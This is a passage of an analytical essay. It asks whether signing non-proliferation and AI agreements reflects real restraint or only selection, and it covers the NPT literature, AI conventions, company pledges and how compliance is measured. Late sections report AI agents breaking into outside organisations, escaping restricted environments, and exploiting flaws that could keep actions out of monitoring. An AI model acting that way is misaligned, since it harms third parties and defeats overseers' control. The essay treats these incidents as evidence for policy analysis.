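Countries in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41 per cent lower than others. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, also took longer to ratify. A formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 per cent, with one exception described below. American aid made little difference to the rate.

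The result for guarantees is less secure than it looks because it appeared only after Verdier accounted separately for the Rio Pact. Members of this alliance between the United States and Latin American countries ratified unusually slowly, and he has no firm explanation for the delay. One possibility is that many of them saw less need for a global treaty because they had a regional one banning nuclear weapons, which opened for signature in 1967.

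Verdier tests which states joined the treaty, but does not test whether they would otherwise have built a bomb. His estimates show that reluctance to ratify followed the pattern he expected, which supports his account of membership. They do not show that any state signed in exchange for a guarantee from the sponsors. Most of the American and Soviet guarantees were older than the treaty, and protected countries may have ratified quickly because they no longer wanted nuclear weapons.

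### When protection removes the desire

That possibility is a problem for the selection objection, which treats a government's desire for nuclear weapons as existing before anyone tried to influence it. Suppose 40 governments would have wanted the bomb without an offer of protection, and alliances had ended the interest of 25 of them by 1970. A researcher whose data start in 1970 would find 15 interested governments and might record the other 25 as never having wanted the bomb.

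The researcher estimating the treaty's own effect would be right to count those 25 as selection, because the treaty did not change their decisions. But it would be wrong to conclude that rewards had no effect, because the guarantees had already influenced those decisions before the treaty existed.

A country's apparent lack of interest in nuclear weapons can depend on other countries' decisions. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told American officials that Sweden could develop them quickly. He said it did not want to, but that this would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. According to Verdier, Sweden kept a weapons programme until 1972. If Erlander meant what he said, whatever kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons was also part of why Sweden did not want them.

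Verdier contrasts Sweden with Norway, which he says dropped the nuclear option as soon as it joined the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in 1954. Norway actually joined in 1949, as a founding member. American protection may still have ended Norway's interest in nuclear weapons, but the timing is weaker evidence for this than Verdier suggests.

Guarantees clearly did not end every ally's interest in nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) counts about thirty states that at least considered nuclear weapons after 1945 and finds that more than half were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of 14 NATO allies had considered them, compared with one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The comparison is unfair to NATO in one respect, because its members were on average richer and more able to build a bomb.

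Lanoszka thinks allies judge a guarantee mainly by the troops stationed on their soil. When they expect a large withdrawal, they start to fear abandonment and become more interested in nuclear weapons. If this is right, a country can lose its interest in nuclear weapons and regain it while the written promise stays the same.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Threats can also end a government's interest before it starts a weapons programme. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this explains why American sanctions seem so ineffective. Once a programme was under way, sanctions succeeded in only three of the 22 cases he examined in a later book.

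Miller argues that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start. Those who depend on the United States have the most to lose, so a credible threat stops them. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that sanctions can hurt least, and they continue even after sanctions are imposed. In Saunders and colleagues, Matthew Fuhrmann compares this with traffic laws, whose effect can't be judged from speeding tickets alone because some drivers slow down to avoid a fine.

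Suppose 20 governments are considering building nuclear weapons, and 15 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions stops 14 of those 15 from starting. The other six governments start programmes, and sanctions persuade one of them to give up. American policy has then stopped 15 of the 20 governments, but observers who look only at the programmes that were started see one success in six attempts.

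The record would look the same if those 14 governments had never wanted a bomb. Miller therefore needs evidence beyond the failure of sanctions, which he draws from a change in American policy. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress passed laws committing the United States to cut off support to countries that took certain steps towards nuclear weapons. Miller treats the threat of sanctions as credible from the late 1970s. If he is right, dependence on the United States should have discouraged weapons programmes much more after that change than before it.

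He tested this on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, measuring dependence by trade, aid and the presence of American troops. He also compiled a data set of American sanctions and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that after 1976, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. When he included membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same analysis, both membership and dependence significantly reduced the odds of pursuit.

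According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards, and neither depended much on the United States.

Two countries are a small sample. If half the governments that might have wanted a bomb after 1980 depended on Washington, there would be a one in four chance that both countries that started programmes were independent of it. The decline could also have other causes. Many of the governments most interested in nuclear weapons had already started programmes before 1980, so fewer were left to start one later.

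Miller argues that the few imposed sanctions that succeeded did so because the target governments had miscalculated. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress passed its laws and did not expect to face sanctions. Iraq and, for a time, Iran gave way because many countries joined the sanctions, which hurt more than the two governments had expected. This is plausible, but it makes the theory more flexible, because Miller can explain a success as a surprise and a failure as something the government had already allowed for.

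### What else changed in the 1970s

Miller's critics mostly accept that the threat of sanctions mattered but doubt that he has separated its effect from those of other causes. In Saunders and colleagues, Fuhrmann points out that the treaty came into force in 1970, only six years before the change in American policy. Miller controls for whether each country had joined, but the treaty could also have changed the behaviour of countries that had not. Adding a measure of the treaty's existence would not help much, because the period since the treaty came into force overlaps almost completely with the period since the policy change.

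Miller concedes that the treaty's effect is hard to isolate, but replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the American laws did not. Six years is a short period, though, and only Libya ratified the treaty before or early in its programme without American pressure to do so. The four cases show that the treaty's mere existence did not stop determined governments, but they are much weaker evidence of how it affected its members.

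Julia Macdonald raises another rival explanation. The main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group in the mid-1970s to restrict sales, which could have reduced the number of new programmes without any threat of sanctions. Miller answers that export controls would have affected everyone, whereas the countries that stopped starting programmes were those firmly aligned with the United States. This is a good reply if exporters applied the rules to friends and enemies alike.

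Jayita Sarkar doubts that the threat was as consistent as Miller claims, because Washington was lenient towards India and towards Pakistan, whose help it needed against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Such exceptions would weaken the threat for any government that expected to be useful to Washington, but they do not show that a more dependent or less useful ally could expect the same treatment.

Verdier and Miller also disagree about when American resolve was strong. Verdier says that from 1977 to 1991 the sponsors lost their ability to punish outsiders, and finds that countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate of other periods. Miller thinks the threat of sanctions became credible at the start of that period.

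Verdier and Miller can both be right, because Verdier means the exporters' collective power to deny nuclear technology and Miller means American power to withdraw aid and protection. A government could be too afraid of Washington to start a weapons programme and still see no need to ratify the treaty. A simpler explanation for Verdier's result is that most of the willing countries had joined by 1977, so those left were harder to recruit whatever the exporters did.

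A government must also be able to escape a threat by complying. Miller (2019) argues that American policy has weakened this condition and recommends prompt, meaningful relief from sanctions when a country makes a deal. In Verdier's first equation, the penalty *d* helps only because it falls on states that refuse. If the sponsors punish a state whether or not it complies, the penalty gives it no reason to comply. The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 gave other governments reason to worry that they would be punished even if they complied.

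Bell et al. (2023) attribute much of America's earlier success to a domestic consensus that made the country's promises credible over the long term. The two arguments fit together, because a government is unlikely to give up a weapons option in return for a promise that the next president may break.

The peaceful nuclear technology that Article IV promises can also make threats more effective. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. A country that relies on imported fuel and equipment has more to lose if its suppliers cut it off. This partly offsets the danger that Article IV attracts governments that secretly want a bomb, although Iraq accepted the technology despite the risk.

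### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea is probably the clearest case of a marginal joiner. It signed the treaty in 1968 but had not ratified it when it began a weapons programme in the early 1970s. It also arranged to buy a French plutonium reprocessing plant. According to Verdier, the United States blocked the purchase by threatening to stop supplying an American reactor under construction and promising to keep American troops in South Korea. Lanoszka dates the American campaign to 1974–76 and says Washington coerced South Korea into ratifying, which it did in April 1975.

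The objection's second step does not hold for South Korea, whose government had wanted nuclear weapons and joined the treaty partly because of pressure. But South Korea's restraint is not good evidence that the treaty itself constrained it, because the dispute over the French plant continued after ratification until American leverage settled it.

The two influences are easier to separate in a later episode. President Carter took office in 1977 planning to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. Midway through that year, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could prevent a weapons programme by giving South Korea the same nuclear protection as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had that protection and American nuclear weapons were stationed there.

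South Korea was a treaty member throughout this episode, so membership cannot explain why the fear of proliferation returned. The American commitment had changed, and South Korean interest in nuclear weapons seems to have changed with it. Carter eventually abandoned the troop withdrawal, and South Korea did not build a bomb, though Lanoszka reports that it continued to violate safeguards into the early 1980s.

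Taiwan differs because it ratified the treaty in January 1970, before the main American campaign against its nuclear work, and needed little pressure to join. Ratifying may even have appealed to it as a way to act as China's recognised government, a status it would soon lose at the United Nations. Membership did not stop it from working towards a bomb. American pressure in the mid-1970s temporarily halted the most worrying activities. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan close a research reactor after a senior nuclear scientist defected with evidence of further weapons work.

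Taiwan's government, like South Korea's after 1975, was formally committed to the treaty, but its conduct followed American pressure. The two cases suggest that the treaty alone was a weak constraint on a frightened government with a capable nuclear industry, though they do not show that it contributed nothing. Washington used some of its influence to get South Korea to ratify, presumably because officials thought inspections and a legal promise would be useful later.

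The treaty and American pressure may also have strengthened each other. Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty made sanctions easier to justify by setting out what countries were supposed to do. Amadae, Miller and colleagues discuss a book that credits the wider non-proliferation regime with keeping the number of nuclear powers in single digits, but says this was possible mainly because the United States led the regime. If pressure alone would stop 20 per cent of weapons programmes, the treaty alone 10 per cent, and the two together 70 per cent, then 40 percentage points would come from the combination, and there would be no correct way to divide them between the treaty and American pressure.

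Lanoszka warns against giving American pressure too much credit in either case. South Korea's programme was at an early stage, which made it an easy target. The United States also dealt with both governments quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other countries may not have learned what happened. That weakens the idea that other allies learned a lesson from the two cases, but they could have learned it from the laws Congress passed, which were public.

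Cleary is more pessimistic in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. He reviews American efforts in South Korea, Iran and Pakistan and over a West German sale to Brazil, and concludes that optimism about dissuading countries from making nuclear fuel is misplaced. All four disputes were over plans already in motion. If Miller is right, pressure should look weakest in such cases, because governments that expected to give in would have avoided the dispute. Lanoszka reaches a compatible conclusion from his own cases, that preventing interest in nuclear weapons is easier than ending it.

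### Evidence that could count against it

Critics can object that no outcome could refute this reasoning. If a country has no weapons programme, defenders of the reasoning say that a guarantee or a threat ended its interest. If it has one, they say that the guarantee was not convincing or the threat not credible. Andrew Coe makes a version of this argument in Saunders and colleagues, saying that inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them anyway. He may be right, but if failure is the only evidence that an inducement lacked credibility, the explanation is circular.

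Measuring protection and dependence before looking at what a country did avoids this problem. Miller does this with trade, aid and troops. His theory would be doubtful if dependent countries had started weapons programmes after the late 1970s as often as independent ones. A single well-protected ally that began a programme despite a clear American threat would also count against it, but would not refute it, because the theory is about probabilities.

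The result of this test depends heavily on start dates. Verdier says that Argentina and Brazil, both members of the Rio Pact, began their weapons programmes between 1977 and 1991. Brown University's profile of Miller lists only Iran and Iraq as starting after 1980. The two accounts agree if the South American programmes began in the late 1970s, but then two American allies started around the time the threat was supposed to have become credible. Whether these cases count against Miller's argument depends on how much each country relied on the United States by then. Researchers should judge that reliance before they consult the list of programmes.

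*North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018), by Miller and Vipin Narang, argues that most theories of proliferation implied that North Korea was unlikely to succeed in building nuclear weapons, because it was poor, ruled by a personal dictatorship and exposed to preventive attack. Its success is evidence against the view that such weaknesses stop a determined government. That success is weaker evidence against Miller's account of sanctions, since North Korea did not depend on the United States.

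If the claim about guarantees is correct, countries should become more interested in nuclear weapons when they lose protection. South Korea in 1977 fits this prediction. Verdier argues that the collapse of Soviet guarantees around 1991 also led North Korea, Iraq and Iran to speed up their nuclear programmes, but only the North Korean case is convincing. Iran was not under Soviet protection, and inspectors were dismantling Iraq's programme by then.

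Eastern Europe is a harder test for the theory. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia lost their Soviet guarantee when the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic did not join NATO until 1999, and Slovakia did not join until 2004. None is known to have sought nuclear weapons in the meantime, which suggests that they did not want them even without a protector. A defender of the theory could answer that they hoped to join NATO and knew that a weapons programme would ruin their chances. Cabinet papers could settle the matter by showing whether ministers rejected nuclear weapons for the sake of NATO membership, in which case the prospect of a reward restrained them, or never discussed the subject, in which case the objectors are right about these countries.

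## What joining an AI agreement shows about restraint

Since 2023 governments and companies have signed several agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), and all of them raise the selection problem. A signature can mean that the signer changed its plans, or that its plans already fitted the text. Four questions help to tell which:

- Could the signer do what the agreement forbids?
- Was it going to?
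- What did the text require beyond its existing plans?
- What did it do once keeping the promise became costly?

Most signatures on an AI agreement can quickly be ruled out as evidence of restraint. Suppose 40 states ban the training of AI systems above a certain size. Six have the computing power to train one, but only two of those had planned to, and a loophole permits one of the two plans. Only the signature of the state whose plan is banned could be evidence of restraint, and that restraint is untested until its government has a strong reason to train the system anyway.

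Companies should be considered separately from governments because they build the most advanced systems. They can hold back without any treaty, and a government that has signed one can still fail to control them.

### A convention with one party

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. It was the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Countries outside Europe may join, and all parties commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

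The Council of Europe lists the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel among the signatories to its AI convention, but lists only the European Union as a party. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the convention had still not taken effect in September, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members.

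Some countries that helped write the treaty have not signed it. Data Phoenix's *Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty* names 11 participants in the drafting from outside the Council and the EU. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay signed, but Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru are not listed as signatories. China took no part in the drafting and has not signed. Countries still sign occasionally, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records Albania's signature in June 2026.

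The convention required little of the EU, the only party that has ratified it. The EU's own AI Act, which is stricter and far more detailed, became law in August 2024, a month before the EU signed the convention.

The American signature could have been more informative, because the United States is home to most of the leading developers. But the Biden administration signed the treaty, and the Trump administration has not ratified it. The treaty also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. Each party can choose whether to apply the obligations to private companies directly or deal with them in some other way. A government could therefore ratify the treaty and comply with it while changing very little.

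In an analysis summarised by Portfolio.hu, the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now its signatories mostly gain a reputation for supporting regulation. Their one duty before ratifying is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

Ratification may be slow simply because parliaments and ministries take a long time, in which case the delay is not evidence of what governments want. Or governments may be wary of the conference of parties, which would start work once the convention took effect, interpret the text and monitor how members carried it out. A government that hesitates for that reason expects the convention to constrain it eventually, which most critics of the text would not concede.

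### Military AI: fewer signatures from the states that matter

Declarations on military AI have lost their most capable supporters. In February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague. About 60 states endorsed a more practical document in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. The third conference was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a list of 20 principles. Neither the United States nor China signed.

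None of these texts is binding, so signing required little of any government and almost nothing of the United States, because the Pentagon already had a directive on autonomous weapons. The United States had also drafted a rival declaration in 2023 in line with its existing policy. An early version included a line that humans should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the version other governments endorsed later that year omitted it. More than 50 states have since joined, but not China or Russia. Removing that line may have helped recruitment, but it also made each endorsement weaker evidence of restraint.

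Refusals are hard to interpret too. In 2025 the United States refused to sign a general statement on AI at a summit in Paris, though China signed it. In 2026 the United States declined to sign principles that resembled its own policy. The Trump administration's dislike of international regulation explains both refusals at least as well as any plan to do what the texts discourage. As with Lupu's ideal points, observers can easily mistake a state's general attitude to agreements for its view on one subject.

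### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have also begun talking to each other about AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that they had just held their first AI dialogue, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At a summit that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which they promise to exchange views on risks and benefits but do not commit either side to any limits.

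In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not authorise major operations by itself. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

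The Chinese account is vaguer. It says that AI must remain under human control but mentions no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The same article notes that President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. Trump added on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing.

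Both governments could automate decisions about major operations, so the promise rules out something they are able to do. Neither is known to have planned to do so, and American policy already required human control over nuclear weapons. Both can keep the promise without giving anything up until one side comes to believe that waiting for human approval would lose it a battle.

Competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

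### What the companies promised

The pledges companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 come closest to a limit on development. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more followed, including firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a system if it could not keep the system's risks below those thresholds.

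Companies set their own thresholds, so each can make its promise not to develop a system as strict or as loose as it likes. The duty to publish is easier to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, all of them signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the pledge, Google by only a few days. The other nine published afterwards, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which did so in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline arrived.

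This is better evidence of constraint than most AI agreements provide, because a company that meant to publish anyway had no particular reason to do it that fortnight. The deadline probably changed at least the timing. Its effect varied, since eight of the 20 signatories were missing from METR's list and xAI met the deadline only with a draft. Publishing a document is also a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a product, and the nine late frameworks show only that the companies were willing to publish.

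The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers one accepted way to meet legal duties that the AI Act imposes on them whether or not they sign. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. About two dozen companies had signed the whole code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

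Comparing Meta with the signatories could at most measure the effect of choosing one route to compliance over another. It would not measure the effect of the EU's rules, because those rules apply to Meta too. Many of the smaller signatories also fail the test of capability, because the safety chapter covers only the most powerful models, which they do not make.

xAI's partial signature is more revealing than a full one. By accepting the safety chapter and rejecting the one on copyright, it showed which obligations it expected to find costly. An agreement that companies can join in parts sorts them more finely than one they must accept or refuse whole, much as Kaplow's combinations of safeguards agreements do for states. But a company free to choose its chapters will tend to choose those that ask least of it.

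### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence" with President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and executives of the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

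The companies promised four layers of checks. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A separate internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently, and a board committee should oversee the whole arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not specify a common auditor or a single method of testing.

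Much of this was not new. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release, partly with independent experts, according to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The White House's *Fact Sheet Biden Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records that the number rose to 15 that year and that Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Of the six signatories of the 2026 accord, all but xAI had made that earlier promise. OpenAI had also had a board committee for safety since 2024. The accord could still change what these companies do, but any change should be measured against what they had already promised and put in place.

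The accord now at least has deadlines. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates they set. The companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. An observer can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is harder to see from outside whether the auditor can stop or delay anything, and meeting the deadlines would not show that.

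### Scoring companies without a baseline

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments on how well they had kept them, judging by their public disclosures. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained system. Because the scores depend on disclosure, a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed.

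Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul AI summit. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. They scored only the documents, so a company could score well with a framework it ignores.

Two projects assess AI developers more broadly, without reference to any particular pledge. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has outside experts grade developers on their general safety practices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models.

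| Study | Companies scored | Result | Scores from before signing? | Outsiders included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Average 53%, highest 83% (OpenAI) | No | No |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | 8% to 35% | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2025 | 7 | C+ (Anthropic) to F | No | One for Seoul (DeepSeek) |
| Transparency Index | 10 to 14 a year | Average 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024, 40 in 2025 | Yes, for Seoul and the EU code | Yes |

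The average of 53 per cent in the first row cannot show whether the 2023 commitments worked. That depends on what the same companies would have scored without them. The commitments made no difference if the companies would have scored 53 per cent anyway, but raised the average by 23 points if they would have scored 30 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute gave an F to DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, and to Zhipu, another Chinese developer, which did. Because DeepSeek is the only non-signatory in this crude comparison, the grades are better evidence of how much signatories differ from one another than of the effect of signing.

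Only the Transparency Index has scores from before the agreements and includes companies outside them, and it was not designed to test either agreement. Its average fell by 18 points in the months when the EU code came into use, but this does not show that the code caused the drop, because the researchers had also changed their indicators and added companies with low scores. A new study could still rescore a fixed group of developers on unchanged indicators before and after July 2025, and compare those that signed the code with those that did not. It would be the first study of an AI pledge with both a baseline and a comparison group, though the companies' different starting points and the Act's legal duties would make the result harder to interpret.

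### A pledge that changed before it could bind

Scores taken in quiet periods don't show what a company does when its promise becomes hard to keep. In February 2026, for example, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment, made in 2023, to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

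Anthropic could have lost its position by keeping the old pledge. Competitors had made similar promises in Seoul, but each company set its own thresholds, so none could count on the others to stop at the same point. Anthropic removed the pledge as competition intensified. A researcher who scored Anthropic against its current policy would find no breach, just as one who looked only at the NPT's current members would not count North Korea's bomb. A state must give three months' notice before leaving the NPT, but a company can rewrite its own policy whenever its leaders choose.

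The pledge may still have constrained Anthropic. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the policy. It might have taken the same precautions without a written rule, but the rule gave staff who wanted them a strong argument, and ignoring it could have hurt the company's reputation. The policy seems to have affected how Anthropic released models when the burden was moderate, but to have stopped constraining the company when following it might have meant falling behind.

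Anthropic's reasoning also resembles Kaplow's account of why states join treaties, since a company will hesitate to pause unless it expects its competitors to pause too. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge is therefore fairly strong evidence that a voluntary promise is fragile when competitors may not keep theirs. It is weak evidence about an agreement binding all developers to the same limit, because such an agreement would remove Anthropic's reason for changing its mind.

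### Pauses that no treaty required

Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it suspended riskier training environments for several weeks.

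OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

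No treaty required any of this. If an agreement obliging developers to pause after an escape had taken effect in August, OpenAI's conduct in September would have looked like exemplary compliance, though the agreement would have had little to do with it. The companies had other reasons to stop. Breaking into other people's computers is illegal almost everywhere, customers were watching, and a developer that cannot contain its agents needs to fix that for its own sake.

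The pauses also show what an agreement could add, since each company decided for itself how long to stop and when its repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If a rule had allowed training to restart only after an outsider confirmed the repairs, it would have required more of OpenAI than the company did voluntarily, and the extra days of pause would be a rough measure of the rule's depth.

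OpenAI signed the White House accord during its September pause and resumed training two days later. A study that compared its conduct in the week before the accord with the week after would wrongly conclude that signing made it less cautious. A study that counted security incidents would probably make the opposite mistake and give the accord too much credit for reducing them. Companies signed after an exceptionally bad summer, and an unusually high number of incidents tends to be followed by a lower one even without an agreement.

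### Where the NPT is a poor guide

The NPT's record is less useful for AI than its fame suggests, partly because even fewer actors matter. Dozens of states could build a nuclear weapon, while perhaps eight or ten companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can train the most advanced systems. Suppose there are eight, and six sign a pledge. If all six keep it and both outsiders break it, the probability of such a clean split arising by chance is 1 in 28. If one signatory also breaks it, the probability rises to about 11 per cent, and the result is no longer statistically significant. Signatures from 180 other states or hundreds of smaller companies would add no evidence, because none of them could break the pledge.

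AI capability also changes much faster than nuclear weapons technology. The NPT could define a nuclear-weapon state by whether it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and a nuclear explosion today is still recognisably the same thing. An invented AI agreement might cap the computing used in any training run at 100 units. A developer signs it when its largest run uses 25 units, and plans to double that figure every year.

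| Years after signing | Planned run | Effect of the cap | What 100 units can do, in units at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | None | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | None | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | None | 400 |
| 3 | 200 | Halves the run | 800 |

The last column assumes that better methods double each year what a unit of computing can achieve. For the first two years, a study would find perfect compliance and no constraint. In the third year, the cap constrains the developer's use of computing, but by then a permitted run can produce a system eight times as demanding as the one the negotiators had in mind.

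Nobody signing an AI agreement today knows how useful the systems of 2030 will be, whereas governments considering the NPT in 1968 knew roughly what a bomb would do for them. This uncertainty weakens selection, since a government cannot easily stay out because of ambitions it has not yet formed. The early signatories should include more members whose later leaders regret joining, Bressler's type 3, than the NPT attracted. These members offer the clearest test of whether an agreement binds, but they are also the most likely to leave or to rewrite their promises, as Anthropic rewrote its own. A study would therefore have to follow every original signatory, including those that drop out.

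Compliance with an AI agreement is harder to observe than compliance with a nuclear one. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, and seismic stations can detect a test, but a data centre used for a training run looks much like any other, and software can be copied without leaving any material to measure. An AI developer also may not know what its own agents have done, whereas governments know whether they are building a bomb. One of the flaws that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of the company's monitoring, and OpenAI's review of past activity led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised incidents. A company can therefore break a promise about its models' behaviour without anyone there intending or noticing it.

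### Making constraint measurable

Negotiators could make an AI agreement much easier to evaluate by deciding in advance what a later study would need. The easiest step is to record each company's conduct before it signs. This record should start before negotiations, because companies may change their behaviour in preparation for signing, as governments did when they lifted currency restrictions before accepting Article VIII.

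Someone could still establish which companies had an outside auditor before September 2026, both among the White House accord's signatories and among companies that did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon. Suppose three of the six signatories had one then and all six do by 2027, while the number among four comparable non-signatories rises from one to two. The share with an auditor would rise by 50 percentage points among signatories and 25 among non-signatories, so the accord's estimated effect would be 25 points. If one more non-signatory hired an auditor, the estimate would fall to zero. But that company might have hired one because the signatories had made auditing normal, in which case the estimate would be zero even though the accord had influenced companies outside it.

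Demanding conditions for entry, such as admitting inspectors before a company gains any benefit, make signing stronger evidence that a company intends to comply. They also make it harder to measure how much the agreement itself restrains its members, because the companies that join already differ more from those that don't. Records of how companies behaved before joining therefore matter even more for judging a demanding agreement than an easy one.

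Staggered entry can help if the companies' own enthusiasm doesn't set the order. Qualified auditors are scarce, so if 12 developers agreed to full audits and the auditors could take on only four a year, a lottery could decide who went first. Those still waiting would have made the same promise and accepted the same future inspections, which would make them a far better comparison group than companies that refused to join. The lottery would show the effect of being audited, but not what the companies would have done without any agreement, and all 12 might improve while they waited.

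Researchers can also randomize within a single company, which helps when there are few actors to study. Inspectors might examine 100 randomly chosen training runs, giving advance notice for only half. If they found violations in 4 per cent of the announced inspections and 14 per cent of the unannounced ones, the ten-point difference would estimate how often companies hid or corrected violations when they expected a visit. It would also help researchers judge how far to trust records that companies compile themselves.

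All this depends on giving access to people who can verify the facts and do not work for the signatory. Without that access, researchers have to measure disclosure instead, as Wang and colleagues did. The accord lets each company choose its auditor and method, so even honest audits may not be comparable. A short list of measurements that every auditor applies would be more useful to a later study than several long reports on different subjects.

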